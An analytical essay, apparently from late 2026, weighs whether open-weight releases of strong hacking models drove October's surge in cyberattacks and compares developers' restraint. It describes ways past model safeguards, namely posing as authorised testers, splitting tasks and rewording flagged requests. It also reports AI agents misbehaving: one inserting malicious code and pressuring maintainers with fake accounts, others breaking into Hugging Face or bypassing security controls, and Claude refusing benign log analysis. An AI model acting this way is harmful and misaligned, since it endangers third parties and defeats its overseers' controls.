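Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since late August, so the warnings made in April can now be checked against about three months of evidence. Incident responders report a sharp rise in break-ins in October, and attackers used AI in several of them. But where investigators could identify the models, they found Claude and DeepSeek, not GLM-5.3.

### What people predicted

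Anthropic warned in its April announcement that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such capabilities spread to less careful actors. Two days later, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers with Mythos would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" for nearly all software, and the result "would be chaos". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

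Lambert, who collected these statements, finds Mowshowitz's fairly reasonable and the other two exaggerated. In early October Lambert had made the opposite prediction. By then GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert concluded that even an accidental open-weight release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". Lambert thought it would have led to more incidents but looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

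By 30 October, after a very bad few weeks for computer security, Lambert still largely stood by this but was "nervous about it" and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected the industry to be forced into a costly change in how it works with software, but distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down.

Both sides expected more incidents, so a rise refutes neither of them. They disagree about how large the rise would be, but neither gave a figure. A quiet September is also a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had been fixing flaws with the help of Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. People who believe the head start helped would also have predicted a quieter autumn. Lambert's inference holds only if those fixes made little difference.

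Security specialists also disagreed. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe predicted that attackers would probably begin automating their work with AI agents before the end of the year. In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that other experts thought established security controls could largely manage the threat.

### Black October

"Black October" is the security industry's name for a month of severe disclosures and break-ins. The most alarming disclosure concerned PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. PHP had contained two serious flaws, now known as PHP2Shell, for about ten years. Researchers found them with the help of AI models, Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, and government agencies and media organisations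 around the world took their websites offline the same day. Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that these shutdowns were precautions, so they don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Both can be true if the researchers found the flaws before 17 October. Attackers would then have either learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently at almost the same time. Independent discovery would mean that similar tools had led both sides to the same flaws.

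Some attacks using the PHP2Shell flaws succeeded. The American cyber security agency CISA said on 21 October that it had seen no exploitation. Five days later, according to Lake, it added the flaws to its list of those under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers targeted four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. Researchers used AI to find the flaws, but that doesn't show that these hackers used AI to exploit them.

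The month's largest loss was at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, where thieves took about $6.3 billion. Binance's own account describes older methods, though a commentator quoted in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) saw the theft as a sign of many AI attacks to come. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) lists a tampered developer download and a fake recruitment process, which helped the attackers reach the devices of Binance's wallet engineers. The attackers also used Binance's internal AI tool, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

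Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, attributes the theft to North Koreans and says AI will soon make such hacks worse. This reading seems right, because an intrusion that took months may have begun before GLM-5.3 was available, and fake job interviews don't require a model that can write exploits.

Press accounts of Black October also include incidents in which AI developers' own systems misbehaved. During tests by AISI in July, for example, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it, but they refused. Such incidents are worrying for other reasons, but they aren't evidence of what happens when hostile people get access to a model.

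### Attacks that used AI

In the clearest criminal case, a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The hacker ran the attacks with DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, and spent about $5,000, or $50 per break-in.

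Spies have used similar methods. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran ARTEX, an open-source framework for coordinating hacking agents, with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East.

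The evidence that Vapor Panda used AI is strong, because its control server sometimes exposed the agents' transcripts and CrowdStrike recovered some of them. The attribution to China and the list of victims come from CrowdStrike, which cites no confirmation from a government or a victim. Trent (2026) stresses in *ARTEX at Scale* that a person directed the agents throughout.

Earlier in October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported a campaign in which attackers stole data from financial institutions. ARTEX can run on different models, so finding it on an attacker's server doesn't show which model the attacker used.

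The case of OpenCode, a coding platform, is less certain. Its founder said on 18 October that an autonomous AI model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users, and some users lost as much as $1,700, Forlini reports. The founder may well be right, but nobody has identified a model, and the pace of an attack isn't enough to tell an AI agent from an ordinary automated script.

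| Attack in 2026 | Did the attackers use AI? | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups studied by CrowdStrike, May to August | Established | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek |
| 1,200 websites, from 25 September | Established | DeepSeek and Claude |
| Vapor Panda, from 17 October | Established | DeepSeek and an unidentified model |
| OpenCode, mid-October | Suspected | Unidentified |
| PHP2Shell attacks on firewalls, October | Assumed | None identified |
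| Binance, late October | Assumed | None identified |

Cost may explain why DeepSeek appears so often. According to Trent, Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion. At the prices AISI recorded in July for its tests on cyber ranges, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $1,200 with Claude Opus. The comparison is rough, because prices change and the group may have used another version of DeepSeek. But *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike also concluded that the main barrier to larger AI-run campaigns is the token budget, not the difficulty of building the software.

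A criminal who can break into a company for $50 has little reason to pay for Mythos-level exploits. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each. One such exploit could work against many victims, so the cost per victim might be low, but the attacker would have to lure people to a malicious page without getting caught. Attackers will probably turn to strong exploit-writing models mainly for targets that cheap methods can't reach.

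### Attacks through supervised models

Much of this activity ran through a closed model whose developer could watch it. The best-known example predates Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the work into steps that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Saxe cites the campaign as an example of the semi-automated hacking that open weights would make easier to hide.

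CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that they, too, often got past the models' safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. Two of the four had only simple harnesses but, according to Geller, still broke into numerous organisations.

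Attackers can also use someone else's account. Knutsson (2026), in *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears*, describes a startup founder who woke to $449 in unexpected charges from OpenAI and Anthropic after someone used stolen access keys. The AI developer's records of such use would point to the startup, at least at first.

These cases weaken the claim that supervised access keeps attackers out, but they don't show that withholding Mythos Preview failed. The attackers used versions of Claude that were on general sale, and Anthropic has reported no malicious activity on any Mythos model. One advantage of supervision is that Anthropic could expose the espionage campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims because the attackers were using its service.

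### How large the rise in October was

The best count of incidents comes from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Sygnia reported three times as many attacks as in October 2025, Kroll 72% more and Booz Allen Hamilton 27% more. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from its regular customers, while Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. Among the 13 firms that gave figures, the median rise was about two-thirds.

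That median is only a rough guide because the firms measured different things. Some counted confirmed incidents, while others counted requests for help, which also rise when an alarming disclosure prompts customers to have their systems checked. Most compared October with the same month of 2025, but Cisco compared it with its 2026 average, which doesn't account for the usual rise in ransomware activity after a summer lull. Victims turned away by one firm can also inflate another firm's count of requests. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, and most of them presumably called another firm.

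Other evidence suggests the counts understate the change. Sophos handled the same number of incidents as a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so the average case took more work. At Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20 people, according to *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026).

Much of the rise that Rapid7 recorded may have come before GLM-5.3's release. The company's count was up 41% on the year, which its vice president, Christiaan Beek, described as a year-long climb. If the climb was steady, the count grew about 3% a month, and only about 6% in the two months after Z.ai published the weights. Beek also said that the number of severe incidents had stayed level. At Sygnia and Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, the strain seems to have come on quickly in September and October. GLM-5.3's release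 could explain that timing, but so, just as well, could hacking frameworks such as ARTEX, which attackers can download for free and run with other models. The experts in the Reuters survey mostly blamed such tools.

Governments and insurers do not seem to have published loss figures for the autumn yet. Even those will need careful interpretation, as the Binance theft shows. The exchange said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, but the theft was still a loss for somebody, and one very large loss can outweigh all the others in a year's total.

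The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation was already short before GLM-5.3. In early August, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reported CrowdStrike's finding that attackers were moving faster. On 17 August, the code-hosting platform GitLab fixed a flaw that let outsiders delete projects with a single web request. According to the security company Field Effect, researchers reproduced the attack within minutes by studying the fix, and attackers tried it within days. The flaw was so simple that exploiting it would hardly have required a strong model.

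### Why the data settle so little

Investigators usually learn which model an attacker used because the attacker made a mistake. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied had left their servers open, and Vapor Panda sometimes had too. Developers of closed models can also find attackers in their own records, but developers have no such records when a model runs on a criminal's machine. Public cases therefore over-represent careless attackers and closed models.

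This bias could be large. Let *s* be the share of AI-assisted attacks that use a privately run open-weight model, *b* the chance that investigators identify the model in such an attack, and *a* the chance that they do so when the attacker uses a developer's service. Among the attacks where the model becomes known, the share that used a privately run model is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)*a*)

As an invented example, if half of all attacks use a privately run model, and 2% of those attacks become known compared with 10% of the others, private models account for only about 17% of known cases. Only two of the cases in the table with an identified model began after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and in this example there is a 69% chance that neither would involve a privately run model. The absence of GLM-5.3 from the record is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. In a ZDNet Korea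 interview, CrowdStrike called the known cases the tip of the iceberg (Bang, 2026).

CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its claim that most of them are hidden is hard to disprove. But the same interview suggests that counts of security alerts may overstate the threat. Over the previous six months, AI agents that bypassed security controls while trying to do their assigned work had set off more of CrowdStrike's alerts than people had, so a company that sees more alerts may simply have adopted more AI.

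Disclosures are an even poorer measure of harm, because they rise when defenders search harder. PHP2Shell was dangerous for years before anyone announced it, and websites became safer once they installed the fix. Lambert similarly reads the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system is working. That reading is too generous where responders are dealing with actual break-ins, but fair for the many who spent October checking whether their customers were exposed.

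A working exploit is only part of an attack. Judging by the title of a post it lists, CrowdStrike expected that difficulty weaponizing PHP2Shell would limit its immediate use. Sabin writes that a team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits, many of which didn't work. Attackers also have to avoid detection. Vapor Panda's agents deliberately stayed away from computers with software that watches for intrusions, which suggests that ordinary defences still work against them.

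Making money from a break-in takes time as well. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom in October, the criminals asked it to wait because they were "too busy currently". If gangs already have more victims than they can extort, a better model for breaking in won't increase their income much until they automate the rest of the business. Damage could therefore lag many months behind capability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can carry out longer attacks than GLM-5.3, has been available to download only since November.

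### Which figures would tell

Counts of severe incidents will be more informative than counts of calls. If firms such as Rapid7 see a steady number of severe incidents while minor intrusions multiply, Lambert's "acceleration" is the better description. If severe incidents double or triple within a year, and hospitals or power companies begin to lose service for days at a time, Wiblin's word will look more accurate. Insurers could supply the most reliable numbers because they know how many customers they cover. Victims who call several firms and customers who only want reassurance can't inflate the rate of claims per thousand policyholders.

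The kind of flaw attackers exploit also matters. Mythos Preview's largest advance was in exploiting well-defended software, so if April's warnings were right, there should be more zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and operating systems. If the growth is mostly in attacks that use stolen passwords and old flaws on neglected servers, cheap agents are enough to explain it, and withholding the best exploit-writing models would have prevented little.

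To inform the dispute over open weights, investigators would have to report both which models they find and whether the attacker ran them privately. If most cases over a year involved Claude and other hosted models, the pressure would be on closed developers to tighten their safeguards. If investigators repeatedly found GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro on criminals' machines, the case for rules on publishing weights would be stronger. Such finds are so hard to make that they would matter more than their number suggests.

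The timing of incidents may help show whether the present surge is a difficult transition or a lasting change. Sabin reports that some defenders expect the surge to continue for 12 to 18 months. A decline in late 2027, even with open-weight models stronger than today's in circulation, would suggest that defenders had adapted. If incidents instead jump within a few months of each major open-weight release, and by more than after closed releases, it will be much harder to argue that publishing the weights makes little difference.

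## Whether other developers hold back too

Anthropic's restraint could also matter if other developers followed its example. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all held something back between April and November 2026. OpenAI limited its most advanced hacking capabilities to approved users. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the two Chinese developers, published their models' weights within about two weeks of announcing the models.

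### Anthropic's nine weeks

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a similar or slightly stronger model on general sale. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company made two products from one model. Fable 5, the version on general sale, has classifiers that detect requests about cyber security, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and at first only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use it. Three days after the release, a government order took both models offline temporarily.

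Anthropic said it released the model when it did because its safeguards were now strong enough. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat them without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market just over a week earlier. Both the safeguards and the filing could have influenced the decision, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

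Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to release the model anyway. In early use, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the classifiers, so keeping the whole model off the market had meant turning away a lot of harmless work to prevent a little that was dangerous. Once Anthropic could block the dangerous work separately, it had little reason to withhold the rest.

A company can probably keep a general-purpose model off the market for only a few months, but it can restrict the model's hacking capabilities for much longer. Anthropic still offers the latest version, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. In April, Anthropic chose about fifty organisations itself, but now any security team can apply to its Cyber Verification Program.

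Anthropic's ordinary models have become better at hacking than the one it withheld. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off. Mythos Preview, the withheld model, scored 29.2%, although the tasks may have changed since. Only Opus 5.5's safeguards therefore keep attackers from using this capability.

### OpenAI's vetting and its August pause

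OpenAI had begun vetting users before Anthropic announced Glasswing. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, OpenAI was piloting trusted access for cyber security on 5 February, when it first gave a model a "High" rating for cyber capability. Tech Brew reports that when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it said it would expand the programme to "thousands" of individual defenders and "hundreds" of teams. OpenAI may have timed that announcement to answer Anthropic's, but it is very unlikely to have designed the whole scheme in a week.

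In June, OpenAI made the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, "more permissive and capable", as Axios put it. A more permissive model refuses fewer requests from approved users. This makes a stolen account more useful to attackers and a mistake in vetting more harmful, though it doesn't itself give attackers access.

OpenAI showed its clearest restraint in August, with Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many well-defended systems without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

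On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, calls this the first time an AI developer had publicly slowed a model's development specifically for that reason.

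OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, an expense that a rival without such monitoring avoids.

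On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, but judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers the most advanced cyber capabilities first, then open them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It would restrict those capabilities for everyone else, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5.

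It is hard to credit Anthropic's example for OpenAI's August pause in training. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, and it paused training after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. It was trying to keep its models from escaping as well as to keep criminals from using them. But the pause shows that a leading developer will delay its most important model, at least for a few weeks.

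### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's weights is better evidence that Anthropic's example spread. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying a model's weights. Z.ai also limited the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. It promised to add partners "through a consistent and responsible process", wording that Baptista and Chen thought echoed Glasswing.

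The delay was short. Z.ai had promised to release the weights around 28 August, two weeks after the announcement, and *GLM-5.3*, noze's review, reports that they arrived three days early. After that, anyone Z.ai refused to verify could download the model. Z.ai's model card lists 37 versions compressed to run on less hardware and three with further training.

Two weeks gave defenders very little time, since open-source maintainers would have closed less than 2% of their backlog at the rate they were fixing the flaws Anthropic reported. Fasano and colleagues also got past the safeguards despite Z.ai's extra work on them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai chose temporary guardrails, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they use the most capable hacking models.

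### Moonshot's trimmed model

Moonshot took less care with Kimi K3 in July. According to TechInformed, American and British government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Moonshot still published the weights.

In October, Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, having noticed the model's hacking skill rising as training went on (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the public version, it removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this version with one trained on everything. Each model got the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to run code of its choosing.

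| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. These figures are Moonshot's own, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

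This is close to the experiment missing from Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3, and it supports Anthropic's view that hacking skill comes largely with general progress in coding. It isn't conclusive, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and may have kept security knowledge from its earlier training. Scores near 90% also leave little room for the security material to show its full effect. Still, if the result is right, a developer can't remove much hacking skill this way without giving up some of the coding skill it wants to sell.

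Moonshot defends the release on the principle that open weights should not extend the frontier of cyber capability. According to Maier, the company says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models have safeguards, and anyone can remove Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so attackers may well gain from it even though it is less capable. Moonshot's rule also lets the permitted level of capability rise with every new closed model, a weakness that Özcan and colleagues saw in OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss.

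On Moonshot's test, the cut put the model below DeepSeek's, which was already open. The result on AISI's ranges was less reassuring, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 there. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights had been released.

### What happened with GPT-2

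OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the closest precedent. GPT-2 was a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February, OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

Others had caught up by then. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he didn't want to undermine the idea that developers should think before they release. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Salesforce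 released a slightly larger language model in September.

A public equivalent of GPT-2 therefore appeared in a little over six months, about as long as open-weight developers took to match Mythos Preview. GPT-2 was much easier to copy, because OpenAI had described its design and training it was cheap. Leahy's decision suggests that one developer's example can persuade someone with no legal or commercial reason to follow it. But his restraint delayed the first public copy by about two months at most, because Gokaslan and Cohen didn't share his view.

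The feared harm was also slow to come. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Tech Brew thinks the fears have proved well-founded, given how much AI-written junk is now online, but most of that came from later and far better models. Gokaslan and Cohen may have been right that publishing was reasonable. But the release of a text generator is a poor guide to the dangers of releasing a model that writes exploits.

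OpenAI published the full GPT-2 eleven weeks after the Brown copy appeared. Anthropic has not reacted to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way. Its newer Mythos models are still well ahead of the models people can download, so restricting them still keeps some capabilities from attackers.

### Why a developer might release anyway

A simple game shows when one developer's example of restraint could change a rival's decision. Suppose that developers A and B both have a model with Mythos-level hacking skills. If only one releases its model without lasting controls, that developer gains customers worth 4 and the other loses customers worth 2. If both do, neither gains customers from the other. Whether one or both release, each developer also loses 3 through attacks on its own systems, lawsuits and public anger at AI companies.

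| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 1 |
| **A releases** | A: 1, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B holds back, A does better by releasing (1 instead of 0). If B releases, A still does better by releasing (−3 instead of −5). B faces the same choice, so both release and end up with −3, although both would have preferred that neither release. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in this version A's restraint doesn't influence B, which will release regardless of what A does.

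Now suppose that a release lowers each developer's payoff by 5 instead of 3. A developer that releases alone gets −1, so each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If the other releases, it still does better by releasing too (−5 instead of −7). Each developer's decision therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible example of restraint can lead both to hold back.

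So one developer's example will lead others to hold back only if developers bear enough of the harm from their own releases. With offensive cyber capabilities, most of the harm falls on hospitals, companies and governments that have no part in the decision. That makes the first version of the game more realistic, unless careless developers lose customers or have to pay damages in court.

Closed developers can also sell a model with its hacking capabilities blocked, an option the table leaves out. By selling Fable 5 this way, Anthropic could win most of the customers without giving attackers the full capability. This kind of restraint loses few customers, which may be why OpenAI chose it too. A developer that publishes weights can't do the same, because users can remove the safeguards. It can instead train the model differently, delay the release, or keep the weights private.

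An open-weight developer could still earn money if it kept its weights private. Z.ai, for example, sells subscriptions to its coding service for $18 to $168 a month. But the developer would lose much of what sets it apart from its American rivals. These different incentives may explain why closed and open-weight developers behaved so differently, even if they care equally about safety.

### The unilateralist's curse

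Even developers that care only about the public good can release too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member judges whether the action would do more good than harm, and one who is too optimistic may take it even if all the others decide against it.

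Suppose that publishing a certain model would do net harm of 1 unit. Each developer estimates the net benefit, with a random error that follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that such an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one of *n* developers wrongly expects a benefit is

1 − Φ(1)<sup>*n*</sup>

This chance is 16% with one developer and 65% with six. The six are no more reckless than the one, but any of them can publish, so the most permissive decides for all. A developer that wrongly holds back doesn't offset another's mistake in publishing.

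Each developer could correct for this by requiring a margin of safety. If all six published only when they expected a net benefit of at least 0.9 units, the combined chance of a mistaken release would fall back to 16%. Alternatively, a developer that is alone in wanting to publish could treat the others' reluctance as evidence against its own judgement, much as Leahy did in 2019.

The calculation assumes that developers make independent errors, but they read much of the same evidence. If they all made the same error, six developers would pose no more risk than one. The calculation also assumes that publishing is harmful, which Z.ai disputes. If publishing GLM-5.3 helped defenders more than attackers, Z.ai was right not to wait for everyone's agreement. The curse is a reason for a developer to be more careful when it disagrees with its peers, but it doesn't establish which side is right.

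### A norm or a sales pitch?

Anthropic's example doesn't seem to have affected the first strong open-weight models released after April, as it should have if it were enough to change rivals' behaviour. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and if Wagner is right, neither company publicly cited safety as a reason for delay. They began to hold back only when their own models became much better at writing exploits. Anthropic probably influenced how Z.ai held back, with launch partners and careful language, more than its decision to do so.

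Both companies also had political reasons to appear careful. Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. A Chinese company that wants to keep its foreign users would want to avoid giving the US government another reason to act.

There is just as much evidence that rivals treated Anthropic's restraint as a sales opportunity. In announcing that it was delaying the weights, Z.ai also advertised a CyberGym score slightly above that of Mythos 5 and argued against closed providers. The security firm 360 had also compared itself with Mythos in June. KrASIA describes cyber security as a "new selling point" for Z.ai, though the company's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

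A company can profit from following a norm. Vetted programmes attract security customers, and a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities. A profitable norm may even last longer than one that depends on sacrifice. But companies will mostly adopt the parts that require them to give up little. Z.ai and Moonshot, for example, published after a two-week delay and the loss of a few points on a test.

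The norm of restraint is stronger among closed developers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, but both have limited their least restricted hacking models to vetted users since April. This restraint still depends on effective safeguards, which not every closed developer has. Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for models from Google and xAI.

The closest thing to a norm for open-weight releases is Moonshot's rule of releasing only models that are less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. By most estimates, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a developer could follow the rule without delaying any release. The rule would cause delays only if that gap shrank to less than three months.

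## What containment can mean once several developers have the capability

Attackers can already download models about as capable as those Anthropic withheld in April and June, and nobody can take those copies back. But closed models have advanced further. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a simulated network that Kimi K3.1 Pro fails to breach, and no open-weight model is known to have matched it. Several strategies might delay attackers from reaching that level or limit the damage once they do. They differ in which route to the capability they block, how much time they could add, and how much they burden defenders.

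### Supervised access

Supervision closes an attacker's easiest route, which is to open an account and ask the best closed model for help. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories in a post on Fable 5's safeguards.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
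| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a wide margin for error lets fewer dangerous ones through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and this hinders defenders. In July, Claude models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs, which is work that Anthropic classes as benign.

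Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests, because attackers are rare. Suppose users make a million security requests, 1,000 of which come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 990 requests from attackers and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If the developer verifies the users behind 90% of the legitimate requests and exempts them, it will wrongly block only about 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that wants strict classifiers also needs to verify its users.

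Checking users also gives developers information that the requests lack. Whenever a model flagged a request, the hacker in Addis Ababa reworded it less aggressively and stressed that he had permission, which worked every time. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. Although a developer can't verify intentions, it can confirm that an applicant works for a real security team.

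If an attacker gets past a developer's safeguards, the developer still has a record of what happened. Anthropic reports that it disrupted malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026 and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Disrupting operations and sharing findings limits the damage, although some victims will already have lost data.

Little of this works for open-weight models, because classifiers and account checks stay on the developer's servers and users can retrain the model not to refuse. Chinese open-weight models often didn't refuse even without retraining.

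| Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused 0% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | Refused 0% | Pogorelec |
| GLM-5.3 | Simulated misuse with simple bypass techniques | Safeguards failed 64–100% of the time | Fasano and colleagues |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's cyber tasks | Refused 0% | Martin |

These tests are small, so a model that refuses none of ten tasks could still have a true refusal rate of about a quarter. GLM-5.2 refused most of a separate set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. Its refusals evidently depend more on malicious wording, which an attacker can leave out, than on the work requested.

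Z.ai could supervise the people who use GLM-5.3 through its own service. But neither its safeguards nor any other provider's stopped Ament and colleagues when they had the model attack Firefox and described the work as a security exercise. Companies that host open models can add a separate classifier, such as Mistral's Shieldstral (described by The Next Web), but an attacker running the model privately will leave it off.

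Closed models' safeguards preserve the full lag of four to seven months as long as they hold. But each strong open-weight release weakens the case for keeping them strict. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so it has less to block as those models improve.

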